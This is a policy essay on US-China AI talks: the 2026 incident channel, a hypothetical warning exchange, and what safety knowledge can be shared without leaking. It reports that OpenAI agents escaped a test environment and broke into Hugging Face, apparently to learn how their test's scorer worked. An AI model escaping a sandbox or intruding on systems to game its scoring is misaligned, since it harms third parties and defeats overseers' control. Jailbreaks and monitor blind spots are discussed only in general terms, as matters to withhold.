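Accounts of what went wrong in Geneva don't quite match. Four attendees told the newspaper that the Chinese delegation dismissed American fears of runaway AI as almost theoretical and soon turned to export controls. Geopolitechs describes the American side as talking a lot about misuse of AI, including misuse by China. Some Americans complained afterwards that Beijing had sent mostly diplomats and general policy officials, who did not seriously engage with the technical risks. Both accounts can be true, since diplomats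 who hear their own country named as a likely culprit will tend to respond with a familiar grievance. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, also thinks Chinese officials naturally see a trap in any American proposal to limit a capability.

After the talks, Biden and Xi agreed in Peru in November 2024 that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. A computer may still sort radar data or draft options as long as a person decides, so the agreement is narrower than the Los Angeles Times suggests when it describes a deal to keep AI out of nuclear command and control. Sun Chenghao, another Tsinghua scholar, calls a total ban on AI in those systems unrealistic and wants the two countries to agree on more detailed red lines. Both sides probably gave up little, since neither had said it wanted machines to launch nuclear weapons. Sullivan valued the agreement because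 it showed that the two governments could agree on something about AI at all.

After that, the official talks lapsed, largely because Washington lost interest. Biden's officials had already left China out of a meeting of national AI safety institutes in San Francisco. Sullivan says he urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue but found them unenthusiastic. He isn't a neutral source, but Geopolitechs also describes the new administration as cold towards the idea. The governments held no formal talks on AI risks for two years after Geneva, although experts and companies kept meeting.

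The hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos changed minds in Washington in the spring of 2026. Trump went to Beijing in mid-May, and the two governments agreed to start an official AI dialogue. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying the governments would set up a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. He thought talks could start within four to eight weeks.

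The US and Chinese presidents decided in May 2026 that their governments should talk about AI, but the talks took eighteen weeks to begin. According to Caixin's *中美经贸磋商在纽约举行 并就人工智能问题举行对话* (2026), the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September for trade talks that included AI. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, while the talks were still pending. If they had broken into a Chinese company instead, the two governments would have had no agreed way to discuss it. This delay is the best evidence that a channel cannot be improvised.

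### What the two governments have set up

Days after the New York meeting, Xi visited Washington, and the leaders approved both a regular dialogue and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House called the subject "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, while the Chinese foreign ministry used "AI". The two statements were otherwise similar and gave little detail. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official at the Council on Foreign Relations, thought that even this might be close to the most the relationship allowed at present.

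In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", The Straits Times reports. This official rationale is very close to the defenders' argument.

The new dialogue is part of the two countries' trade negotiations. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes China's commerce ministry, which placed the September round under the "economic and trade consultation mechanism". Li's *China announces 10 outcomes from latest trade talks with US* (2026) reports that the ministry later listed the AI arrangement among ten outcomes of the trade talks, alongside tariff cuts on $30 billion of imports.

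Linking the AI dialogue to the trade talks gives it regular meetings and senior attention that it might not attract alone, because both governments badly want the trade talks to continue. But the dialogue is now led by two trade negotiators, a US treasury secretary and a Chinese vice premier, even though the Americans complained in 2024 that China had sent generalists to a technical discussion. A quarrel about tariffs could also stop the AI talks, and Kimmel says that unrelated issues have derailed such efforts before.

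The arrangement soon faced such a test. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that both sides had confirmed the next AI round for 27 November. On 25 November Washington announced a plan for new tariffs on major trading partners, including 20 percent on China. A Chinese spokesman replied that his country reserved the right to take "necessary measures", according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). By 4 December there seems to have been no public report that the AI round had taken place, though officials may have met quietly. People outside the two governments could not yet say whether the channel had a phone number, a staff or a definition of an incident.

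### The Shenzhen understanding

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that both sides accepted that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

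This understanding appears in no written statement from the talks, VOA reports. Bessent has described it both as covering "any military decisions", which could include a drone's choice of target, and as covering only "major" operations. The Chinese account is vaguer. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), the state news agency Xinhua reported that Xi told Trump the countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", a phrase he also uses about civilian AI. Volny's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report, notes that the Chinese foreign ministry mentioned no limits on military systems. It also raises the question of whether a commander would have to confirm every strike or could approve a whole operation once. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government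 has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

On the day of Bessent's interview, Trump told reporters that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what the guardrails would be or when the two sides would negotiate them. At the summit, Trump had said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

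An incident channel would be more useful if both militaries followed the rule that Bessent described, because a person who has to approve an attack can wait for a phone call, while software that strikes back within seconds leaves no time for one. But the Chinese military wants AI so that it can decide faster than its opponents, as Liao points out, and commanders under pressure may come to approve whatever the machine recommends. A human would then be involved, as the understanding requires, but would not have stopped to check with anyone before approving the attack.

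### If the agents had hit a Chinese company

Suppose that in July 2026 OpenAI's agents had broken into a Chinese company that hosts AI models.

The company's engineers would probably have noticed first. They would have seen altered logs and several hundred programs working together, apparently from American servers. The company would have had to report a break-in this serious to the authorities, so an official in Beijing might soon have had a report of what looked like a foreign intelligence operation.

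Nobody in Washington would have known what was happening, because OpenAI didn't know yet either. If Beijing had called to ask, an honest American duty officer could have said only that he knew of no such operation and would check. To say more, he would need companies to report accidents to him quickly and to search their records when he asked.

This is why Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to a state office, which is far too slow for a government trying to decide whether it is under attack. The law also defines such incidents largely by death, injury or catastrophic risk, so a break-in that hurt nobody might not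 count.

The governments would also have to agree on a threshold for warning each other. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an autonomous agent gaining unauthorized access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The imagined break-in would meet Triolo's threshold, but it probably wouldn't cause enough harm to meet Chan's.

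Chan's threshold would keep the line free for emergencies, but the two sides would not use it during the days when a misreading is most likely, before anyone knows how much damage there is. An intrusion alarms its victim because of how it looks, and a few hundred coordinated programs in a network look hostile whether or not they have broken anything. Triolo's lower threshold suits the purpose better, provided that routine cases go to technical staff. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, proposes that the most dangerous cases, such as an incident that affects nuclear command systems, reach the two leaders quickly.

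Once OpenAI had recognized the agents as its own, Washington could have sent a short warning stating when they left their test environment, which internet addresses they were using, and whether OpenAI had shut them down. It could also have said that no part of the US government had ordered the intrusion, and listed what was still unknown. The Chinese company could have used the addresses to block any agents still running. The warning would not have needed to describe the model or explain how the agents got in.

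Even a message this short needs a shared vocabulary. Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both "safety" and "security". An American who wrote that the agents had escaped during a "safety test" could seem to be admitting to a security exercise, which sounds like practice for hacking. The true explanation would not have helped much. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that the attack seemed aimed mainly at understanding how the test's scorer worked. An official who had never heard of such behavior would think this was a poor cover story.

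As a remedy, Xiao has proposed narrow areas for cooperation, including a dialogue on terminology and risk frameworks, and scenario exercises that the two countries would run jointly or in parallel. If officials on both sides had already worked through a case in which agents attack a company to learn about their own test, they would find that explanation familiar when they heard it in a real crisis. The two countries would have to develop the vocabulary together, though. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, who also wants them to exchange incident reports, says that China would not accept being "folded passively" into frameworks that the United States had defined alone.

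Beijing would still have to decide whether to believe the message, since a government that had ordered the attack would also deny it. This is LaRoche's problem. A phone line does not solve it, but timing could help. A spy would rarely tell the victim about a break-in the victim had not yet noticed, because the victim would throw him out. An early warning with usable addresses is therefore more convincing than a denial that follows an accusation. In the real case, Hugging Face went public four days before OpenAI identified the agents, so Washington could have sent a believable warning only if OpenAI had caught the escape as it happened.

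The roles could also be reversed. If a Chinese company's AI agents got into an American hospital, the company would report to the Chinese authorities, and an official in Beijing would have to choose to tell Washington. Nobody outside China would know if the official chose not to. The channel is much weaker in this case because it depends on officials volunteering embarrassing news to a rival.

### The record of unanswered calls

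Critics have a simpler objection: in past crises China has not picked up the phone.

The closest parallel to an AI accident may be the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999, during NATO's war with Yugoslavia. American bombs killed three Chinese journalists. The US government said its intelligence officers had picked the wrong building, an explanation many Chinese never believed. Bill Clinton had to wait a week before Jiang Zemin would talk to him, although the two governments had set up a presidential hotline the year before.

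In April 2001 a Chinese fighter jet and an American spy plane collided near Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the American crew made an emergency landing on the island. American officials spent hours trying to reach anyone in authority in China, which held the 24 crew members for eleven days while diplomats argued over how much regret the United States would express. In 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, the communication line worked, but China chose not to take Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin's call. Its defense ministry said that shooting down the balloon had not created the proper atmosphere for a conversation.

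This record damages the case for a channel. It suggests that Chinese leaders refuse to talk when they are angry, and that their subordinates will not talk until the leaders have settled on a position. A new channel to the same people would probably fail in the same way.

One reply is that these were all requests for a conversation, whereas an incident warning can be a written message that needs no response. The hotline that Washington and Moscow set up after the Cuban missile crisis carried text rather than speech. A Chinese technician could receive a list of internet addresses and pass it on without committing his government to anything, and his superiors would have a strong reason to read it, since their own networks would be at risk. This is a good answer when an American system has caused the accident and Washington is giving the warning, but it doesn't help when Washington needs an answer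 from Beijing.

The dedicated technical staff Triolo calls for would also help, because engineers who have exchanged routine reports for a year are more likely to read an urgent one than a general is to take a call from the Pentagon. He thinks a channel could remain useful in tense periods but says whether it lasts will depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. Unofficial contacts have lasted through such periods. *From Geneva* (2026), a Brookings paper, says mutual interest rather than trust has sustained Brookings' Track 2 dialogue with Tsinghua. But scholars can keep talking because they don't speak for their governments, so their example is weak evidence of what officials would do in a crisis.

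The United States has been an unreliable partner too. It let the official dialogue lapse for two years, and many Chinese observers doubt that an American commitment will outlast the president who made it. This doesn't make China more likely to answer, but it means the United States would have to keep its own end of the channel staffed through changes of government.

### What the line has to be worth

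How much do unanswered calls matter? It is possible to put the dispute in terms of four numbers. Let *p* be the chance in a given year of an AI incident that would escalate without a call. Let *a* be the chance that the other side answers in time, *d* the chance that an answered call prevents the escalation, and *L* the loss if it does escalate. The channel pays for itself if

*p* × *a* × *d* × *L* > its yearly cost.

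Nobody knows these numbers, so the values below are only illustrations.

| *p* | *a* | *d* | What the channel is worth each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 20% | up to 0.6% of *L* |
| 10% | 5% | 20% | up to 0.1% of *L* |
| 1% | 30% | 20% | up to 0.06% of *L* |
| 10% | 0% | 20% | nothing |

The last row is the critics' case, in which China never answers and the channel has no value, however likely or terrible the crisis is. The critics are right about this, but the answer rate has to be very low before the channel costs more than it saves. Suppose the escalation would cost $100 billion and the channel costs $20 million a year to staff. With *p* at 10 percent and *d* at 20 percent, the channel breaks even if China answers one call in a hundred.

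The real cost could be higher than $20 million, because the exchanges might leak useful knowledge or Beijing might demand concessions for keeping the line open. If these losses cost the United States the equivalent of $1 billion a year, China would have to answer half the calls for the channel to be worthwhile, and its record gives no reason to expect that. A line that carries only warnings should cost close to $20 million, while one that grows into a broad exchange about models and safeguards could approach $1 billion.

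The calculation also ignores the harm a message can do. A false denial that Beijing later exposes would make later messages less credible, so *d* should be the chance that a call helps minus the chance that it makes things worse. And *a* has to be the chance of an answer during a crisis, when an answer is least likely, because a line that works in calm periods may still fail in a crisis over Taiwan.

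The two governments could at least learn something about *a* before they need it by reporting small incidents to each other and seeing how fast the replies come. Experts told VOA before the Shenzhen summit that a first exchange of information about recent incidents would be enough to make the November meeting a success. If Beijing did not reply even to reports of small incidents, Washington would have good reason to expect silence in an emergency.

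## Keeping exchanges narrow to limit leakage

An incident warning can be as short as a list of internet addresses, but a conversation about how to test AI models or make them refuse dangerous requests contains much more that could leak to a competitor.

Most defenders of engagement accept that leakage is a real risk, but they argue that experts can keep an exchange narrow by discussing only subjects from which a rival would gain little. The "safe zones" that Xue Lan proposed at the Capitol panel rely on the same idea. Researchers who have tried to define these zones don't entirely agree on which subjects belong in them.

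### How safety knowledge helps a rival

The simplest example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a model's answers and mark the ones they prefer, and the developer trains the model to give answers they would rate more highly. This can teach the model to refuse requests for bomb-making instructions, but it can also teach it to write better computer programs. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) calls RLHF directly dual-use, and adds that it can teach a model Communist Party ideology as easily as American values. Developers published the method years ago, so it can no longer leak. The worry is that some future method will have the same double effect while it is still secret.

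Other safety work helps a rival only after some adaptation. A test of whether a model can hack, for example, consists of tasks and a way of scoring them. A developer can train a model to hack better by running it on those tasks thousands of times and rewarding it whenever the score goes up. RAND also mentions mechanistic interpretability, which studies what happens inside a model to judge whether it is safe. In a few cases its discoveries have inspired more efficient model designs, which are especially useful to Chinese developers because export controls limit the chips they can buy.

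Safety knowledge can help a rival even without making its models smarter. RAND compares it to "seatbelts and brakes", which let people drive faster. A Chinese commander who doubts that an AI system will follow orders may keep it away from weapons. If American researchers helped make the system more controllable, he might start using it while it was still unreliable enough to cause a crisis.

This last argument is convincing for armies and power grids, where operators have strong reasons to wait for reliable systems, but less so for commercial products. Chinese companies already release most of their models without publishing safety results, which suggests that a lack of safety work isn't delaying many releases. The argument also counts against safety research that Chinese scientists do entirely on their own. Anyone who accepted it in full would have to hope that Chinese AI stays dangerous,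 even though an accident in China could easily harm Americans.

An exchange can also reveal what a country's tests fail to detect. Suppose an American evaluator mentions that a test for hidden sabotage works only when the model writes out its reasoning. An honest Chinese engineer would check whether his test has the same weakness. But someone who wanted to get a sabotaged model into an American company would now know how to hide the sabotage.

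Joint AI safety research can also expose secrets that aren't about AI. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, give the example of a study that estimates how much damage AI-led hacking could do to a country's digital infrastructure. Doing this well requires detailed knowledge of the infrastructure, which researchers in a joint study would have to share with the rival.

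### Where researchers draw the line

RAND draws the line between technical and non-technical subjects. Its commentary suggests that the safer course may be to avoid cooperating on technical matters and to talk about how institutions manage risk. The subjects it considers less risky include:

- risk management frameworks, which both countries already have
- "if-then commitments", in which a developer promises certain precautions if a model reaches a certain level of ability
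- "red lines", the thresholds at which a model's abilities or behavior should cause more concern
- lessons from setting up and running an AI safety institute
- incident reporting

These subjects are less risky because experts can discuss them without revealing the most sensitive technical details. The United States might also learn from China about incident reporting. All three of China's regulations on AI systems at the time required some form of it, while American policymakers were still discussing the idea. RAND admits that even this kind of help could have the seatbelt effect, since a company with better risk management may deploy its models with more confidence.

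RAND partly accepts the objection that China's researchers are good enough to discover most American technical secrets themselves, but argues that a lead of a few months could still be important, especially if AI progress speeds up. That argument has become stronger since January 2025 because AI companies now use AI for much of their research.

Bucknall and colleagues think a ban on technical subjects would be too broad. They name four risks of cooperating with a rival on AI safety. The work could advance dangerous AI capabilities everywhere, help the rival more than one's own side, expose other national secrets, or give a malicious partner a chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software. They then assess four areas of technical work against each of these risks.

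| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Helps the rival more | Exposes other secrets | Lets a partner do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification (checking claims about AI systems and computing power) | Unlikely in most cases | Avoidable if the checks cover only facts both sides know | Inspectors could see hardware and security systems | A hidden backdoor could fake compliance |
| Protocols (agreed procedures and standards) | Little risk on established topics | Minimal | Avoidable by skipping sensitive topics | No direct harm, but states can bend standards to their own advantage |
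| Infrastructure (shared software and computing power) | Possible, but probably a small effect | Less likely to go unnoticed | Depends on whether it builds on national systems | Especially open to misuse and tampering |
| Evaluations (tests of models) | Unlikely, except indirectly | Techniques and scoring methods could help directly | Serious for hacking, low for biased content | Low for shared test questions, higher for joint testing |

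Bucknall and colleagues conclude that verification and protocols are easier areas for cooperation than infrastructure and evaluations, though they don't say rivals should avoid the latter two. Protocols are the easiest because they consist mostly of what everyone already knows. Rivals could, for example, agree on what counts as an "AI incident" without describing any model.

The ratings for evaluations are the most useful part of the analysis because they identify what would leak. Testers use elicitation techniques to get the best possible performance out of a model, so they can find out how dangerous it could be. For example, researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its answers on many tasks. Testers adopted the trick, and developers built it into some of their products. A rival can use a technique like this as soon as they hear about it. A good measure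 of a dangerous ability can also help a rival who wants that ability, by showing whether they are getting closer to it.

The rating for infrastructure is less persuasive. The authors argue that a shared system is unlikely to give a rival a big advantage without its partners noticing, because they could all see how the others were using it. That may be true of a shared computing cluster, but a rival can copy shared software and use it where its partners can't see.

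The paper's authors say that they do not investigate the benefits of cooperation or try to identify the best areas for it, and they don't claim that their lists of risks and areas are complete. A government can therefore use their ratings to judge which conversations are less dangerous, but not which are worth having. Their agreement with other defenders of engagement is also weaker evidence than it might seem, because the 22 authors include two RAND researchers and Scott Singer, whose own proposals are among the most detailed available.

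### The nuclear locks

Defenders often point out that the United States has helped a more dangerous rival before. In the early 1960s it shared basic designs for permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorization, with the Soviet Union. This also protected Americans, because a rogue Soviet officer could have started a war that neither government wanted.

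The Americans withheld sensitive information about the weapons themselves. Bucknall and colleagues, who rely on the political scientist Jeffrey Ding's 2024 article *Keep your enemies safer*, say this was possible because the early locks were simple enough for an engineer to explain without explaining the bomb.

According to RAND, earlier contact between experts helped the Americans and Soviets cooperate on the locks, while a lack of such contact hindered cooperation with China and Pakistan, even though circumstances otherwise tended to favor sharing. American officials also feared that better locks would encourage Pakistan to keep its weapons at a higher state of readiness. This fear, another example of the seatbelt problem, helped to persuade the US government not to share.

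American and Chinese nuclear experts did have some contact. Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, recalls that the two countries began to cooperate on nuclear science, nuclear power and civil nuclear safety and security soon after the political opening of the early 1970s. RAND presumably means that contact about weapons was missing. Hecker describes China as "a latecomer in all and eager to learn", and American critics still tend to picture it this way in any scientific exchange. In AI the two countries are much closer in ability, and each could teach the other more and has more to hide.

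The analogy with AI fails in several ways. A lock doesn't make a bomb more powerful, whereas RLHF makes a model more useful as well as safer. The lock was also a separate device, while developers train much of a model's good behavior into the same parameters that hold its abilities. Finally, the lock worked, but nobody has a reliable method for keeping a very capable AI system under control, so Americans could share only tests and partial remedies today.

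The comparison is even weaker for open models, because once a Chinese company publishes a model's weights, anyone who downloads them can train the safeguards away. A government with perfect instructions for building AI safeguards would still have to stop its companies from releasing such models.

### Sharing how to look for risks

Knight and Singer propose that the two countries discuss how to look for risks but not the specifics of what they find.

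Under this rule, experts could discuss how to organize red teams, the groups that attack a model to expose its weaknesses. They could compare ways to use AI models instead of human experts as attackers, or to test agents that browse the web on their own, but they would not reveal successful tactics. Knight and Singer would also allow talks about safeguards outside the model, such as content filters and limits on use, but not about methods that require access to its inner workings. The outside safeguards are the closest AI equivalent to the early nuclear locks, because an engineer can describe a filter without explaining how the model behind it was built.

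Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, proposed a narrow agenda for the Beijing summit in May. He wanted the governments to start with methods for testing models for extreme risks, which are still immature and mostly unstandardized in both countries. He argued that neither side should explain how it prompts models to disclose sensitive data, or share the specialist knowledge in fields like biology that developers feed into models. He also wanted American officials to work closely with the leading AI companies, because they know best which disclosures would reveal trade secrets, but to remember that the companies have their own interests. He rejected any deal that trades chips for safety promises.

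The rule is slightly misleading because both proposals keep some methods of looking for risks secret, such as a clever prompt that extracts dangerous information from a model. Experts can share how they organize a test but should withhold the techniques that make it succeed, the dangerous knowledge it uses, and the detailed results.

### A meeting about biological tests

Suppose American and Chinese experts meet for two days to compare their tests of whether AI helps people make biological weapons. In one test, of the kind Knight and Singer describe, volunteers with different amounts of training attempt a task in a secure laboratory. Some have an AI model and the rest use only published literature. If the volunteers with the model work faster or make fewer mistakes, the model is helping them.

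Applied item by item, the two proposals would sort the contents of the meeting roughly as follows.

| What an expert might bring | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| How to recruit volunteers and divide them into groups | Share | This is ordinary trial design |
| Rules for laboratory security | Share | An accident in either laboratory could harm both countries |
| The principle of replacing a dangerous experiment with a harmless one | Share | It makes testing safer and reveals no biology |
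| The particular harmless experiment chosen | Doubtful | The choice may show which step of making a weapon is hardest |
| How to organize a red team | Share | The structure doesn't reveal the tactics |
| Prompts that overcome a model's refusals | Withhold | They may work on other models, including American ones |
| Biological test questions, answers and specialist training data | Withhold | They could teach a model or a person |
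| The result that should trigger stronger safeguards | Share | It is safe if stated as an outcome, such as how many more beginners succeed |
| How often the test misses a dangerous model | Doubtful | It warns honest testers but also helps anyone who wants to cheat |
| The general design of a filter outside the model | Share | It doesn't show how the model works |
| The filter's known gaps | Withhold | They are instructions for getting past it |
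| The finding that a particular public model gives dangerous help | Doubtful | Both countries need the warning, but the details could spread the danger |

The last item is the hardest. Suppose the Americans find that a Chinese model, free to download, guides beginners through a dangerous step. If they follow the rule strictly, they say nothing, and the model stays in circulation. They would do better to name the model and say how serious the problem is, without describing the step or the prompts. The Chinese developer would then know where to look and could at least hold back the next version, though it could not recall the copies people already had.

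Biosecurity specialists could review the choice of experiment before the meeting and remove it from the slides if it revealed too much. The rate of missed dangers is easier to discuss for a general type of test than for one in use. An American could safely say that written exams are a poor guide to what people can do in a laboratory, but should not say which dangerous models his own agency's exam failed to catch.

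The experts also have to keep to a list like this during the conversation. A good scientist who hears about a test will ask why it worked, and a friendly colleague will want to answer. The experts would therefore need to agree in advance on which questions they won't answer, because they can't take back an explanation once they have given it.

### Whether a test is an answer key

Some critics would say that the list already includes too much. They would argue that a rival who knows how you test for a dangerous ability can use the test to train a model that has it, or train a model to pass the test without making it any safer.

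How much a shared test would help someone build a dangerous model depends mainly on how quickly the test produces a score. A computer can mark an automated hacking test in seconds, so a developer can use it to train a model through many thousands of attempts. The tasks and scoring program are then nearly as useful for building a dangerous model as for testing one, and experts should not exchange them. A biology laboratory study takes weeks and needs human volunteers, so nobody can run it thousands of times to train a model. Biology is therefore a better subject than hacking for an exchange about test design, although its content is at least as dangerous.

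Cheating is the more serious problem. A developer who knows the questions in advance can teach the model to refuse only those. A partial solution is to share the test's design but keep the questions secret. Bucknall and colleagues report early demonstrations of secure testing environments that keep the test data private. They also point out that developers who compete for good scores on a safety test may make safer models. That is true only if the test measures safety well, and current tests often have reliability problems.

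### Whether narrow exchanges are too thin

The opposite objection, that safe exchanges may be nearly useless, is harder to answer. An exchange is safe when the other side learns little from it that it doesn't already know, and a competent laboratory in Shanghai could work out most of the items marked "share" for itself.

Chinese scientists already know a good deal about testing models for extreme risks. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory tested 18 large language models in seven areas of extreme risk and found biological and chemical risks in most of them. According to Singer, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said the laboratory's results were similar to Anthropic's own. This suggests that China's best laboratory would learn little from a discussion of test design, which limits the benefit to the laboratory as well as the risk of leakage.

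The defenders' best reply is that some exchanges are valuable even if nobody learns anything new. For example, laboratories can agree on a study design so that their results are comparable. If an American laboratory reports that a model greatly helped beginners, and a Chinese laboratory reports that a similar model did not, the difference means little unless both used similar tasks and volunteers. But comparing results requires sharing at least the headline findings, so the rule against sharing findings would need an exception for them.

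RAND also replies that meeting now builds relationships on which later cooperation may depend. The nuclear locks example gives this only limited support, since it includes one success and two failures. Experts can also help each other avoid mistakes that published papers leave out, such as a badly chosen comparison group that ruins a year's work.

However, Chinese safeguards may be weak mainly because companies give them a low priority, rather than because they lack knowledge. Knight and Singer cite US government research in which DeepSeek's 2025 model R1-0528 accepted malicious instructions 12 times more often than leading American models. Standard tricks for getting around safeguards worked on DeepSeek's models 94 percent of the time, against 8 percent for comparable American ones. Yet Chinese companies know how to train a model to avoid subjects, since their models routinely avoid political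 ones. Resisting a determined attacker takes more skill, and American advice might help with that. But if the main problem is the companies' priorities, a seminar on red teams won't change them. Knight and Singer say that cooperation is only as valuable as the technical capacity each side brings.

Narrow exchanges offer a modest benefit at a modest risk of leakage, which is enough to justify limited engagement. They are much less useful to people who want talks to lead to restraint, because comparing laboratory studies gives neither government a reason to slow down. A joint slowdown would also need verification, which requires each side to show the other far more.

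### Distillation and other leaks

Defenders of engagement can point out that China has much better ways to acquire American AI than these exchanges. One is distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese firms of doing this to American models "at an industrial scale" since at least late 2024. The firms were DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies said the firms had obtained billions of tokens, or fragments of text, through millions of requests to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*.

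The agencies called distillation a legitimate technique but objected to the misuse of accounts, the disguised connections and the efforts to get around the American companies' controls. They also made two much bigger claims: that distillation was, in words quoted by CyberScoop, "the core—not merely a supplement" of the firms' strategy for developing AI, and that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of it.

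China's commerce ministry called the accusation baseless, according to National Law Review's *China's Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of "Industrial-Scale" AI Distillation* (2026). It described distillation as a neutral method that companies everywhere use and said American developers had disclosed their own extensive distillation of Chinese models. The ministry accused Washington of double standards and threatened countermeasures if the United States used the issue to suppress Chinese companies. It also said China was still willing to hold government talks on AI.

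This reply defends distillation in general more than it answers the charge about disguised accounts. The US hasn't fully proven its case in public either. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* says that the advisory listed the models each firm had targeted and how it had hidden its requests. Anthropic and OpenAI have made similar accusations, but they compete with the firms they accuse. Four of the named companies did not immediately respond to AP's request for comment, according to its article *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). The copying probably happened on a large scale, but outsiders will find it harder to check the claims that it was the core of the firms' strategy and that Beijing knew about it.

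If the agencies are even roughly right, distillation has given Chinese developers far more than a discussion of laboratory volunteers could. Open research is another large route, and ending official safety talks would close neither. Bucknall and colleagues found that China overtook Britain in 2017 as the most frequent foreign partner of American researchers on AI safety papers, and that it kept that position in the later years for which they had full data.

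Leaks from safety exchanges could still do harm, even though distillation leaks more. Distillation copies a model's outputs, while careless experts could reveal things that no user can get by asking, such as which attacks a company's tests fail to catch. The two kinds of leak could also reinforce each other. According to a White House memo from April 2026, quoted by Lawfare, the distillation campaigns used tens of thousands of proxy accounts and "jailbreaking techniques to expose proprietary information". An American who explained at a safety meeting how his company detects such accounts, or which jailbreaks still work, would help the next campaign, so both subjects belong on the list of things to withhold.

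The accusations also make it harder to decide whom to invite. Singer wants American developers involved because they know their own products best. By the same reasoning, the most useful Chinese participants would come from companies like DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai, which the American agencies accuse of copying. In The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, the Singapore researcher Manoj Harjani says private companies are a key element missing from the official effort. The talks will have little influence on how Chinese companies build and test their models unless those companies take part, but then the Americans will have to assume that anything they say could reach the engineers who train the next Chinese model.

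## Whether talking to China costs the United States its lead

Leakage would give away some American know-how, but critics also make a larger charge, that talks could make the United States lose the race. They say that discussing shared dangers encourages Americans to slow down, that China would carry on regardless, and that a Chinese lead in AI would be worse than anything the scientists at the Capitol feared.

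### Where the charge comes from

The most influential version of this argument is in "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, the long essay that former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in 2024. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to produce a century of military progress in less than a decade. To show what a technological lead can do, he cites the Gulf War, in which the American-led coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead and lost 292 people, while 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died. He thinks a lead of one to three years on superintelligence could be just as decisive, and that a few months might be enough if AI systems began to improve themselves quickly.

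He calls the hope for a safety treaty "fanciful". Nuclear arms control worked in the 1980s because each side kept thousands of warheads, so a side that secretly built more would have gained little. But if a head start of a few months on superintelligence wins everything, cheating is irresistible, and each side knows that the other is tempted too.

Aschenbrenner would still accept slowing down and making deals. He wants the United States to have a lead of about two years so that it can "cash in" part of it, for example by delaying for six months at a dangerous moment. Once America is clearly going to win, he would offer China a share of the benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs, in exchange for accepting safety rules. He objects to negotiating restraint too early, but that objection has little bearing on a hotline for accidents.

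The 2026 version of the argument is cruder. On 13 September President Trump rejected calls for a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins" (Exame, *A 'guerra fria da IA'*, 2026). Leavy's *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (2026) endorsed his position three days later. Bessent said that if China took the lead, "nothing else would matter", according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*. Aschenbrenner wanted a lead partly so that America could be careful, but Trump sees no need for caution and has called the fear of AI a "hoax".

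### Talks that require no slowdown

Supporters of limited engagement answer that it wouldn't cost the United States its lead, because exchanging warnings doesn't require anyone to slow down. Trump's actions support their argument. Less than two weeks after he refused to slow American AI, he and Xi approved an official dialogue and an incident channel.

Policy experts also recommend both talking to China and building data centers faster. In an August 2026 report, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, advised Congress to ensure that companies can build data centers in America. It next recommended that the government use its dialogue with China to write joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capability and to prepare verification measures.

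A critic could answer that the talks are how a slowdown starts. This objection has some merit, because verification measures are useful mainly to countries that may later agree to limit something, and IFP says it wants to keep that option available. But Americans who want a slowdown did not get the idea from Chinese diplomats, and ending the talks would not change their minds. IFP notes that in July more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination.

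### Brakel's reply to Aschenbrenner

Supporters of engagement for restraint can't use this defense, because they do want a slowdown. They have to show that racing is worse.

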